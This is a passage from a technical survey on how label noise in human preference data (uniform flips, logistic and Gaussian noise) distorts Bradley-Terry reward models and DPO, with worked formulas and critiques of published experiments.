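Uniform flips make the fitted gaps finite. The better option of every pair now has a recorded share of 1 − ε, so each pair considered alone implies the same gap:

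fitted gap = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

In a logistic preference model, flipping otherwise consistent answers with probability ε gives a fitted utility gap between two options of ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.94 at ε = 0.05, 2.20 at ε = 0.1 and 1.39 at ε = 0.2. The fitted gap depends only on the flip rate, so it is the same for a barely noticeable difference and an enormous one.

With several options, the fit is again a compromise between pairs. If the respondent always ranks A over B over C and the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted utilities at ε = 0.2 are evenly spaced at 1.94, 0.97 and 0, whether the true utilities are 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 99 and 0. An experiment with such a respondent can show whether a method recovers the order of the options, but not whether it recovers how much better one is than another. Testing that requires a respondent whose choices, before any flips, depend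 on the size of the utility gap.

In a small dataset, the flips may also fail to make the utilities finite. Suppose the respondent answers each of the three pairs 15 times, so that A appears in 30 comparisons. At ε = 0.05, the probability that none of these 30 answers is flipped is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. A then still wins every time, and its fitted utility is infinite. Anyone who averages fitted gaps over many simulated datasets has to decide in advance how to handle these runs. A common solution is to add a small penalty on large utilities, but the penalty then partly determines the size of the gaps.

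### The cost in comparisons

Flips also make it harder to tell which of two similar options is better. For a small gap, the clean share for the better option exceeds one half by about Δ/4, and flips reduce this excess to (1 − 2ε)Δ/4. The standard error of the share stays at about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. For the excess to be the same number of standard errors as before, √n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), and so

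comparisons needed with flips ≈ comparisons needed without flips × 1/(1 − 2ε)²

| Flip rate | Cost factor | Comparisons to detect a gap of 0.2 at two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 400 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 630 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1,100 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 2,500 |
| 40% | 25 | 10,000 |
| 50% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

No number is enough at 50% because the term (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) vanishes from the distortion formula.

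Chowdhury and colleagues find the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate. Their bound requires roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to guarantee the same performance as ordinary DPO on clean data. It assumes a simplified language model whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, and a dataset that covers those features well. Because it is an upper bound on the error, it doesn't prove that every method needs this many comparisons, but the calculation for near-ties shows that part of the increase is unavoidable.

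For larger gaps, the number of comparisons needed depends on the question. Even at ε = 0.2, a few comparisons are enough to show that an option with a lead of 3 is better. Measuring that lead takes many more. Even a researcher who knows ε and inverts the distortion formula would need about 11 times as many comparisons as with clean choices to estimate a gap of 3 with the same precision, and 3.3 times as many for a gap of 1. The factor is higher for large gaps because the recorded share barely changes near its upper limit. At ε = 0.2, the share is 77.2% for a gap of 3 and 79.6% for a gap of 5.

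### Weights on features

Many simulations define an option's utility as a weighted sum of its features, such as the accuracy and brevity of a summary, instead of giving each option a separate utility. The weights form a vector with a direction (their relative sizes) and a length (their overall scale). The direction alone determines how options are ranked, while a greater length raises the predicted probability that people choose the higher-ranked option.

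Uniform flips shrink the length of the fitted weight vector. Whether they also change its direction depends on how the features vary across comparisons. According to Luo and colleagues, who draw on older statistical results, the direction stays the same if the flips are independent of the features and the feature differences between the two options are spread symmetrically around zero in all directions. Independent, normally distributed features with equal variance have this property. The recorded choice then depends on the features only through the utility gap. Among comparisons with the same gap, any other combination of features is as likely to favour one option as the other, so the flips don't change the direction of the weights.

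The direction can change in a design without this symmetry. Suppose the true weights are 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, and the two summaries in each comparison differ by one unit in only one of these features. The utility gaps are then always 3 or 1, and at ε = 0.2 the fitted weights are 1.22 and 0.57. Accuracy now seems to matter 2.1 times as much as brevity instead of three times, and the weight vector has turned about 7 degrees towards equal importance. A new summary that is one unit more accurate but 2.5 units less brief would have a higher true utility than the original, but a lower fitted one. Skewed features can have a similar effect if the largest gaps come mainly from one feature, because those gaps shrink the most.

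Luo and colleagues measured both kinds of error in simulations with 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and 10 or 50 normally distributed features. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression, which is equivalent to DPO in this setting. Its relative error is the distance between the fitted and true weights, divided by the length of the true weights. This error was 0.16 without flips and rose to 0.36, 0.56, 0.73 and 0.87 at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If flips had only multiplied the weights by 1 − 2ε, the errors at those rates would have been 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The actual errors are higher because of sampling error and because many of the gaps were large enough to shrink further.

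The direction of the fitted weights was also less accurate. Averaged over the four flip rates, the angle between the fitted and true weights was 22 degrees, versus 9 degrees for a fit to the clean labels. Since the features were symmetric, the flips didn't tilt the direction systematically. By the factor above, flips should multiply the sampling error by 1/(1 − 2ε), which averages 2.6 over these flip rates. Multiplying the clean-label angle by 2.6 gives 22 degrees, so sampling error alone can explain the larger angle, and more comparisons would reduce it.

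More comparisons don't remove a tilt caused by selective flips. In another simulation, the same researchers concentrated the flips in comparisons with high values of a combination of features unrelated to the true preference. With normally distributed features, the direction was again preserved. With skewed features, the average angle was 16 degrees at a flip rate of 10% and 58 degrees at 40%, compared with 9 degrees for clean labels. At 40%, none of the methods they tested recovered the direction.

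In their most extreme example, which doesn't require skewed features, a respondent always chooses the option with the higher utility, and the noise flips exactly those comparisons in which a second set of weights would lead to the opposite choice. The recorded choices are then identical to those of a consistent person with the second set of weights, so no method could recover the first set from the choices alone. If feature differences are equally common in all directions, two sets of weights 18 degrees apart disagree on 10% of comparisons. Flipping that 10% turns the fitted weights by the full 18 degrees, whereas uniform flips at the same rate would leave their direction unchanged.

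## Measured effects on reward models

The formulas in the previous section assume unlimited data and a separate utility for each option. A reward model has limited data and shared weights, so researchers have to measure how noise affects it. Accuracy, the usual score, measures only how often the model ranks the chosen response first. Calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match the actual choice frequencies. Value error is the distance between the predicted and correct rewards. Flipped labels can distort the rewards considerably while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

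### Noise in graded labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* measures accuracy after adding noise to HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people graded each comparison on a seven-level scale from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict these grades and tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public sets of comparisons on which guessing scores about 0.5.

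One study added noise by replacing grades with ones drawn uniformly at random from the seven levels. The average RewardBench score fell from 0.843 without noise to 0.757 when half of the grades were random and 0.532 when all of them were.

These percentages are the shares of grades replaced, not flip rates. If the original grade is +2, a random replacement favours the other response in three cases out of seven, favours the same response in three, and is a tie in one. Replacing half of the grades therefore reverses 21% of the preferences. If r is the share of grades replaced, the flip rate among grades that are not ties after replacement is 3r/(7 − r).

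| Grades replaced | Flip rate among grades with a winner | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 23% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 36% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The other type of noise shifts a grade up or down by one level with equal probability. It never reverses a preference. A grade of +1 becomes a tie or +2, and a grade of +3 becomes +2 or stays at +3. Even when the researchers applied this noise to every grade, the RewardBench average was 0.846. This shows tolerance only for errors in the strength of a preference. The shifts have no consistent direction, although the paper presents them as a model of annotators who consistently overrate or underrate differences.

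The shift results also indicate how much the scores vary by chance. With 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the grades shifted, the RewardBench averages were 0.828, 0.829, 0.808 and 0.846. The lowest score came at 75% and the highest at 100%, so differences of three or four points are probably weak evidence of an effect from the noise. The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random grades is about that size. According to the paper, performance at this level matches the clean baseline, which is true of RM-Bench but not of RewardBench.

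Scores for single categories are even more erratic. A model trained with all grades random scored 0.480 on safety but 0.668 on reasoning. It may have given higher scores to answers with some surface property that the correct answers happened to share. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model trained at a flip rate of 50% similarly tended to order responses by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

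### Accuracy after flips

An earlier experiment used ordinary flips. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models from four base models on four public preference datasets and flipped up to half of the labels. They reported how much of its peak accuracy each model kept at a flip rate of 30%:

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
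| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues concluded that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. However, expressing accuracy as a share of its peak can make the loss look small, because random guessing is already right 50% of the time. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would achieve 71% of that peak. A model that kept 78.9% of the peak would have an accuracy of 55%, only five percentage points better than guessing.

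Later studies also found that accuracy falls slowly at first, but not that it stays flat. In *Aligning to Illusions*, which used HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%. The model was at chance at a flip rate of 50%, so at 30% it had lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. *PaTaRM* (2025) found that the best RewardBench score of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model declined steadily as the flip rate rose. The paper's own model, which judges responses against written criteria, did better with 10% to 20% of the labels flipped than with none. The paper's explanation is that mild noise disrupts superficial shortcuts.

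A small change in accuracy can also hide many changes in individual comparisons. At a flip rate of 10%, the model in *Aligning to Illusions* ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably also occur between two training runs on the same labels.

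### Why accuracy can hold while the gaps shrink

Accuracy depends only on which of the two responses gets the higher reward. Flipping labels with probability ε = 0.2 shrinks a reward gap of 3 to 1.22, but this does not by itself change accuracy. Accuracy falls only where estimation errors exceed the smaller gap, mostly when the two responses are close in utility.

More data reduces those errors. At a flip rate of 30%, near-ties need about six times as many comparisons as they would without flips, but a dataset with many redundant comparisons can supply them. Shen and colleagues found that training on 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, depending on the model, was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy from the full dataset, while SafeRLHF required at least half.

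Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, models trained on HH-RLHF should have kept about 95% of their accuracy when 30% of the labels were flipped, and models trained on SafeRLHF should have kept less. But three of the four base models kept less on HH-RLHF than on SafeRLHF. The exception was Llama 2 Chat, possibly because its developer had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF.

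*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a larger simulation, drawing 300,000 labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless choice. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, but the data fit it slightly less closely. Under noise, the theory guarantees the trend only with more comparisons.

### Confidence and calibration

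*Aligning to Illusions* measured the mean reward gap between chosen and rejected responses on unaltered test data. The gap halved at an estimated flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters). At 16.3%, DeBERTa's accuracy had fallen by only one or two points.

DeBERTa's result is roughly what the compression formula predicts for original gaps of about 2.7. Gemma's is harder to explain, because even the smallest gaps shrink to 1 − 2ε of their original size, so with unlimited data the mean gap should have halved at a flip rate of 25% or less. Larger models may tolerate more noise, as the paper suggests, but the estimate comes from a curve fitted to five flip rates, with three training runs at each. The accuracy figures from Shen and colleagues don't show a benefit of size, since Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters lost more accuracy on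 HH-RLHF than the two smaller models did.

Shen and colleagues found that reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose, for every dataset and model size. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that the share of test pairs the model ordered correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero at a flip rate of 50%. The share it ordered wrongly with high confidence did not rise, so the model had become less confident rather than learning the opposite preferences.

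Confidence and accuracy can also rank datasets differently. On RewardBench pairs, the probabilities predicted by models trained on LMSYS and HH-RLHF collapsed towards 0.5 faster than those from models trained on the other two datasets. But the LMSYS models kept 92% to 95% of their accuracy on their own evaluation data, among the best results in the experiment.

Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. To compute it, researchers group predictions with similar probabilities, compare the average prediction in each group with the share of cases in which the predicted choice occurred, and average the differences. Shen and colleagues entered every pair in both orders, because if the chosen response always came first, every probability above 0.5 would be correct by definition.

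For models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench pairs, calibration error fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 at a flip rate of 30%. Flips can lower calibration error by offsetting a model's overconfidence, even if the model makes more mistakes. Suppose a model gives its preferred response an average probability of 0.90 but is right only 72% of the time. Its calibration error is about 0.18. If training on flipped labels lowers the average probability to 0.77 and the accuracy to 68%, the error falls to about 0.09. Dividing all rewards by a suitable constant would also have reduced the overconfidence, without any loss of accuracy.

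Flips worsen the calibration of a model that starts out well calibrated. If it correctly gives the better response a probability of 95% and flips at ε = 0.2 reduce this to 77%, its calibration error on clean labels rises from 0 to 0.18. In the extreme case, a model that gives every response a probability of 0.5 has a calibration error of zero, as Shen and colleagues point out, but is useless for choosing between responses.

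### Errors in the reward values

To measure value error, researchers need a correct value for each response. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used datasets that score each response individually. They converted high scores to 1 and low scores to 0, with the cutoff at the mean according to the main text and at the median according to the appendix. They then flipped each label in the training and validation data with 20% probability and left the test data unchanged.

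A 20% flip rate in this experiment is not equivalent to a 20% flip rate in the experiments above, because this experiment flips the labels of single responses rather than of comparisons. If one response is labelled 1 and another 0, independent flips at 20% leave the labels favouring the same response in 64% of cases, tied in 32%, and favouring the other response in 4%.

The researchers report three statistics. Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between predictions and test labels, so large errors count more. Mean absolute error (MAE) averages the differences without squaring them. R² compares the squared error with that of always predicting the average label, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect predictions. The model trained without any correction for noise had these errors:

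| Dataset | MSE | MAE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.258 | 0.087 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.315 | 0.395 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.273 | 0.642 |

HelpSteer has the lowest MSE but also the worst R². Together, these imply that always predicting the average label would give an MSE of 0.091, so the model barely improved on that. A baseline this low means about 90% of the test labels are the same. MSE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the labels vary.

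Even a model that perfectly separated good responses from bad ones would have some value error. If 20% of the training labels were flipped, it would learn to predict 0.8 for good responses and 0.2 for bad ones, because those are the shares of each that are labeled 1. It would still rank every good response above every bad one, but each prediction would be off by 0.2, giving an MAE of 0.2 and an MSE of 0.04. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this effect alone could account for most of the MAE of 0.273 and nearly half of the MSE of 0.089.

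The paper gives no results for the uncorrected model on clean labels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the flips. The paper's own method matches predictions to labelled responses by similarity of text and label, and leaves out the worst-fitting share of the data. On UltraFeedback, this method had an MSE of 0.107 at a flip rate of 20% and 0.104 at 5%. Much of the uncorrected model's MSE of 0.120 therefore probably has other causes, such as how hard the scores are to predict from the text. The flips affected only a small network on top of a frozen language model, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do to a model trained as a whole. On PKU-SafeRLHF, using a frozen Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion reduced the uncorrected MSE from 0.087 to 0.078.

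In a simulation with a known reward function, researchers can also measure regret, the true reward lost by relying on the learned function. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) made 10% to 80% of the training comparisons ambiguous by drawing their choice probabilities uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6. On average, an ambiguous label is equally likely to favor either answer, so making 80% of comparisons ambiguous corresponds to a flip rate of about 40%. As the share of ambiguous comparisons rose, regret on clean test data increased and varied more between runs.

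A model's own rewards don't reveal such losses. In *Aligning to Illusions*, reward models chose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Models gave their choices higher rewards when they had more responses to choose from, even if they had been trained at a flip rate of 50%. But the reward model trained on the original labels scored the 50% model's choices no higher than random ones. The original model's own choices improved the score by 0.335, but that model also did the scoring.

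### When the test labels are wrong too

In most of these experiments, the clean test labels are the dataset's original labels, so a model's accuracy on them measures how often it agrees with the original annotators, including when they were wrong.

The number of labelling errors in HH-RLHF is uncertain. *Aligning to Illusions* cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators and infers baseline noise of 10% to 15%. That seems too low, because if both sides made independent errors at the same rate ε, agreement would be (1 − ε)² + ε², and 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. Some of the disagreement may reflect taste instead of error. Pan and colleagues used an automatic error detector, which flagged 39% of the HH-RLHF labels. But they counted 321,600 labels, exactly twice the number of training comparisons, so the detector seems to have judged each response separately.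 A good response can lose to a better one without any labelling error, so the 39% does not measure how often preference labels are flipped.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the HH-RLHF test set and flagged 450 of its 8,552 pairs as suspicious. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed errors in 191. At least two of three AI judges agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The total depends heavily on how strict the judge is, and the audit didn't check most of the unflagged pairs.

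Wrong test labels make a model look more robust than it is because they shrink measured differences. If 25% of the test labels were wrong at random, the 4.5-point drop at 30% flips would correspond to a true drop of 9 points. Toner and Storkey (2024) prove in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* that measured and true accuracy are linearly related for classification with any number of classes, if the errors are uniform. Their proof doesn't cover errors that depend on the example, but in their experiments noisy validation labels were still good enough to decide when to stop training.

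Systematic labelling errors can make the worse model score higher. If annotators tended to choose the longer response regardless of quality, a reward model with the same bias would score well on their test labels, and adding flips to the training data would not reveal the bias. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that one leading reward model agreed with the wrong label on 78% of the benchmark items that its method identified as mislabelled, compared with 38% for the model's peers. According to the paper, this is consistent with the model having seen the benchmark during training, or with its developers having tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Correcting those labels would lower that model's score and raise its competitors' scores.

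## Noise that grows as the two options get closer

Uniform noise flips answers to easy questions as often as answers to hard ones, but people make more mistakes and take longer as the two options get closer. This happens when they judge which of two sounds is louder or which of two numbers is larger. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022), in *The gradual nature of economic errors*, found that errors in economic choices also increased gradually as the options' expected values converged.

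Their tasks had objectively correct answers, which makes the evidence stronger. Most studies have to estimate utilities from the choices themselves, using a model that already assumes more errors near a tie, so the assumption can produce the pattern it is supposed to explain. According to *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*, the two most common choice rules, based on logistic and normal distributions, both include this assumption. Gap-dependent noise builds the same assumption into simulated data.

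### Logistic and Gaussian errors

Let Δ be the size of the utility gap, and let the clean label be the option with the higher utility. Logistic noise reverses this label with probability

P(reversal) = σ(−Δ/γ)

where γ is called the temperature. At γ = 1, a gap of 0.2 leads to a reversal 45% of the time and a gap of 2 about 12% of the time. A higher temperature makes every comparison less predictable.

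A respondent with logistic noise at γ = 1 answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. The reader from the first section preferred summary B to A in 5 of 15 comparisons, or one third, which is about σ(−0.69).

To simulate Gaussian noise, the researcher adds a separate normally distributed error with standard deviation δ to each utility and records whichever option now looks better. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of √2δ, so

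P(reversal) = Φ(−Δ/(√2δ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Studies of decision aiding also use this version for their simulated respondents.

| Utility gap | Logistic, γ = 1 | Logistic, γ = 2 | Gaussian, δ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 48% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 44% | 38% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 28% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 12% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

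With δ at about 1.2γ, the two methods are almost interchangeable except at large gaps, where Gaussian errors become rare much faster.

With Gaussian noise, the researcher must also decide whether to draw new errors for every comparison or keep the same error for each option throughout. New errors suit the simulation of a person whose impressions fluctuate, since the answers can contradict each other and form cycles. Fixed errors produce a strict but partly wrong order, so cycles never occur. This suits the simulation of a flawed reward model, which gives a response the same wrong score every time.

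Logistic noise can also represent disagreement among people who each answer consistently. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the Bradley-Terry model from annotators who each have a fixed bias towards certain responses, so all the randomness comes from which annotator answers. We can't tell from such data whether one person would repeat her choice.

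A common mistake is to apply gap-dependent reversals to choices that are already random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) by design models flips as a second step, after people have answered according to the Bradley-Terry model, whereas logistic noise describes the answering itself. If a researcher first draws Bradley-Terry choices and then reverses them with probability σ(−Δ), the better option's share falls from 55% to 50.5% at a gap of 0.2, and from 88% to 79% at a gap of 2. The fitted gaps are then 0.02 and 1.32, so the larger is about 67 times the smaller instead of 10 times. The researcher can avoid this by discarding the recorded choices and drawing new ones from the utilities.

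### Where the gaps come from

Uniform flips require only a list of binary choices, but gap-dependent noise also requires the size of the gap between the two options in each pair. A recorded choice of A over B shows only which option won, so the researcher must get the gaps from ratings or from a reward model that they are willing to treat as correct.

Ratings are convenient but may be poorly calibrated. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) use score differences from UltraFeedback, where language models rated each response, and call them "proxy margins" because no human supplied them. They also note that annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores. They propose asking which of two preferences is stronger, which orders the gaps by size without numerical scores, although a simulation would still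 need a scale.

When two options have equal ratings, the label is a coin toss under either type of noise. These pairs have no clean label to compare the result with, so the researcher has to leave them out of the flip rate or count them separately.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds Gaussian noise directly to UltraFeedback ratings and tracks the win rate against GPT-4 as the variance grows. The number of reversed preferences depends on the gaps between ratings as well as the variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on each rating reverses the order of two ratings 24% of the time when they are one point apart, but only 1.7% of the time when they are three points apart.

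A reward model can estimate the gap in quality between responses that nobody has rated, but its mistakes then become part of the simulation. The noise depends on the gap between the model's scores. If the model wrongly scores two responses as nearly equal, the simulated respondent will answer inconsistently even when people find the choice easy.

### Tuning the noise to a target flip rate

The same temperature produces different flip rates in different datasets, depending on how many comparisons are close. To compare gap-dependent noise with uniform flips at 20%, the researcher has to find the temperature at which the average reversal probability is also 20%:

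average over all comparisons of σ(−Δ/γ) = target flip rate

The average reversal probability rises steadily with γ, so a simple search can find the γ that gives a target average. For a dataset of five comparisons with gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, γ = 1 gives an average of 25%, which is too high if the target is 20%. Lowering γ to 0.68 gives 20%, with individual reversal probabilities of 43%, 32%, 19%, 5% and 1%. For Gaussian noise, the same search gives δ = 0.81.

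In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) adjusted the temperature until the average flip probability was within 0.1 percentage points of the target. They used two sets of statements, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and the other about a willingness to make acausal trades. A linear classifier trained on a language model's internal representations of the statements served as the true reward. A 20% flip rate required a temperature of 3.7 for one set and 20.3 for the other, so a temperature copied from another paper doesn't determine the flip rate without that paper's utilities.

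Averaging the reversal probabilities is more precise than counting simulated reversals. A count based on 1,000 comparisons has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points when the true rate is 20%. A finite temperature gives a rate of exactly 50% only if all the gaps are zero, so Im and Li set the temperature to infinity for the 50% condition.

If the utilities of two responses to a prompt are independent draws from a normal distribution, the spread of that distribution determines the flip rate at a given temperature. Sun and colleagues calculate that annotators are right about 67.5% of the time (a flip rate of 32.5%) when the temperature equals the standard deviation of the utilities, and about 77.8% of the time (a flip rate of 22.2%) when the temperature is half the standard deviation.

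### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

Answers with logistic noise favour the better option with probability σ(Δ/γ). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with every utility divided by γ, so with enough comparisons an ordinary fit gives

fitted utility = true utility / γ

up to the usual constant. At γ = 2, options with utilities of 5, 3, 1.5 and 0 get fitted utilities of 2.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 0. The gaps still add up, their ratios are unchanged, and the result doesn't depend on which pairs the dataset contains. Uniform flips have none of these properties, because they shrink large gaps by a greater proportion.

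Logistic noise is harder to detect than uniform flips because no test on the choices alone can distinguish noisier answers from weaker preferences. It also makes similar options harder to order. At noise scale γ, ordering them takes about γ² times as many comparisons as at γ = 1. For example, detecting a gap of 0.2 takes 400 comparisons at γ = 1 and about 1,600 at γ = 2.

For DPO, dividing the rewards by γ has the same effect as multiplying the penalty strength β by γ. The best language model for a reward r chooses responses in proportion to π_ref × exp(r/β), and replacing r with r/γ turns the exponent into r/(γβ). With unlimited data, training with β = 0.5 on answers at γ = 2 therefore produces the same model as training with β = 1 on answers at γ = 1. A developer could undo this effect by lowering β, but the extra sampling error would remain.

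Gaussian noise slightly violates the Bradley-Terry model, in the opposite direction from uniform flips. At δ = 1.2, true gaps of 1, 3 and 5 appear in the recorded choices as 0.96, 3.2 and 6.4. Large gaps look too large because Gaussian errors almost never reverse the choice between such unequal options. Few datasets have enough comparisons of very unequal options to show the difference.

### Three types of noise at equal rates

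*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is the standard reference for comparing these types of noise in language models. Robotics researchers had earlier built B-Pref, a benchmark with several simulated respondents. Gao and colleagues considered some of these respondents unsuitable for text, such as one that judges only the last part of each option. They kept uniform flips and logistic noise, and added Gaussian noise to represent the errors of an imperfect reward model.

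The experiment covered two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. For each task, Gao and colleagues:

1. trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on the human preference data, and treated its scores as the true utilities;
2. fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to perform the task;
3. sampled eight responses per prompt from this model and grouped them at random into four pairs;
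4. labelled the pairs with one type of noise, at flip rates from 5% to 50%;
5. trained the model on these labels with DPO, and measured how often the reward model from step 1 scored its responses above those of the model from step 2.

The clean labels contained no errors because that reward model defined the true utilities. This avoids the unknown errors in human labels, but the results show how well DPO satisfied a reward model rather than people.

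They tuned γ and δ on 1,000 examples per task, raising the value in steps of 0.01 until they reached the target:

| Flip rate | γ, summaries | δ, summaries | γ, dialogue | δ, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 2.90 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 40% | 3.90 | 6.50 | 2.45 | 4.00 |

The published values of δ don't match its definition, which matters to anyone reusing them. Gao and colleagues define δ as the standard deviation of the error on each response, which would make it about 1.2 times γ. At every flip rate below 50%, their δ is instead 1.6 to 1.8 times γ, as one would expect if it were the standard deviation of the error on the gap. Adding errors of the published size to each response would produce a flip rate of about 25% where the table gives 20%.

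When the flip rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. DPO still improved the model at a flip rate of 45%, with a win rate above 50%, but made it worse when the labels were completely random.

Newer results are consistent with the slow initial decline. Nishimori and colleagues trained DPO with uniform flips and ten seeds per condition. As the flip rate rose from 0% to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 84.5% to 79.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 55.5% on another. They didn't test flip rates above 40%, where Gao and colleagues saw the steepest losses.

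At equal flip rates, Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of noise, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. This is surprising, because gap-dependent noise mostly reverses choices between nearly equal options, so one would expect uniform flips to do more harm. With clean labels, the chosen option in the dataset with five gaps would lead by 1.34 on average. At a flip rate of 20%, logistic noise reduces this lead to 1.11 and uniform flips reduce it to 0.80. The win rate may not reflect this difference, because it counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. A comparison of average rewards would have been more sensitive.

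Im and Li provide some support for the conclusion with a larger model. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on their two sets of statements, using DPO and two related methods. They compared uniform flips with logistic noise at flip rates from 0% to 50%, averaging ten runs per condition. Accuracy fell similarly under both types of noise, slowly at first and then almost linearly towards 50%. It held up longer for the statements about acausal trades, where the model's internal representations more clearly separated statements that express the behaviour from those that don't.

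Their theory gives a reason for this when the examples form two well-separated clusters. The trained model then stays accurate as long as enough labels in each cluster are correct, and the average flip rate determines how many are correct. The argument is weaker for data with many pairs of nearly equal options, because the errors concentrate near the boundary that the model has to learn.

The conclusion also doesn't apply to errors that depend on a visible property of the responses. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a training method designed to tolerate noise did worse than ordinary DPO when label flips depended on response length and affected at least 20% of labels.

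### Filtering out the close calls

Gao and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the damage. A stronger drift penalty generally did not help and sometimes made the results worse. This makes sense for logistic noise, which already acts like a stronger penalty. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered performance significantly.

Filtering by confidence worked better. Each pair's confidence was σ(Δ), calculated from the reward model's utilities, and only pairs above a threshold were used for training. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of at least 1.39, removed more than half of the data but still consistently improved results for logistic and Gaussian noise. Filtering didn't help against uniform flips. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and lowered performance for every type of noise.

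In the dataset with five gaps, for example, a threshold of 0.8 keeps only the comparisons with gaps of 2 and 3. With logistic noise, this lowers the flip rate from 20% to 3%. With uniform flips, the rate stays at 20% because the remaining comparisons are as likely to be wrong as the removed ones.

The benefit is an upper limit on what a developer could achieve, because the filter used the exact gaps between options, taken from the same reward model that had generated the noise and later scored the results. A developer would have to estimate those gaps from noisy data, and would often keep a close comparison or discard a clear one.

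The filter must also have ignored which response the label favoured. Otherwise every flipped pair would have had a confidence below 0.5, and even the lowest threshold would have removed all the errors, whatever their type. But the flip rate under uniform flips was the same at every threshold. The experiment therefore tested whether dropping close calls helps, not whether wrong labels can be detected.

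### Reward models at six noise levels

Sun and colleagues used logistic noise to compare ways of training a reward model. In their formula, the annotator is right with probability σ(βΔ), where β measures annotation quality and is unrelated to DPO's penalty. It equals 1/γ, so their six quality levels translate into these temperatures:

| β | γ | Errors, harmlessness data | Errors, helpfulness data |
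|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 37% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 33% | 34% |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5% | 5% |

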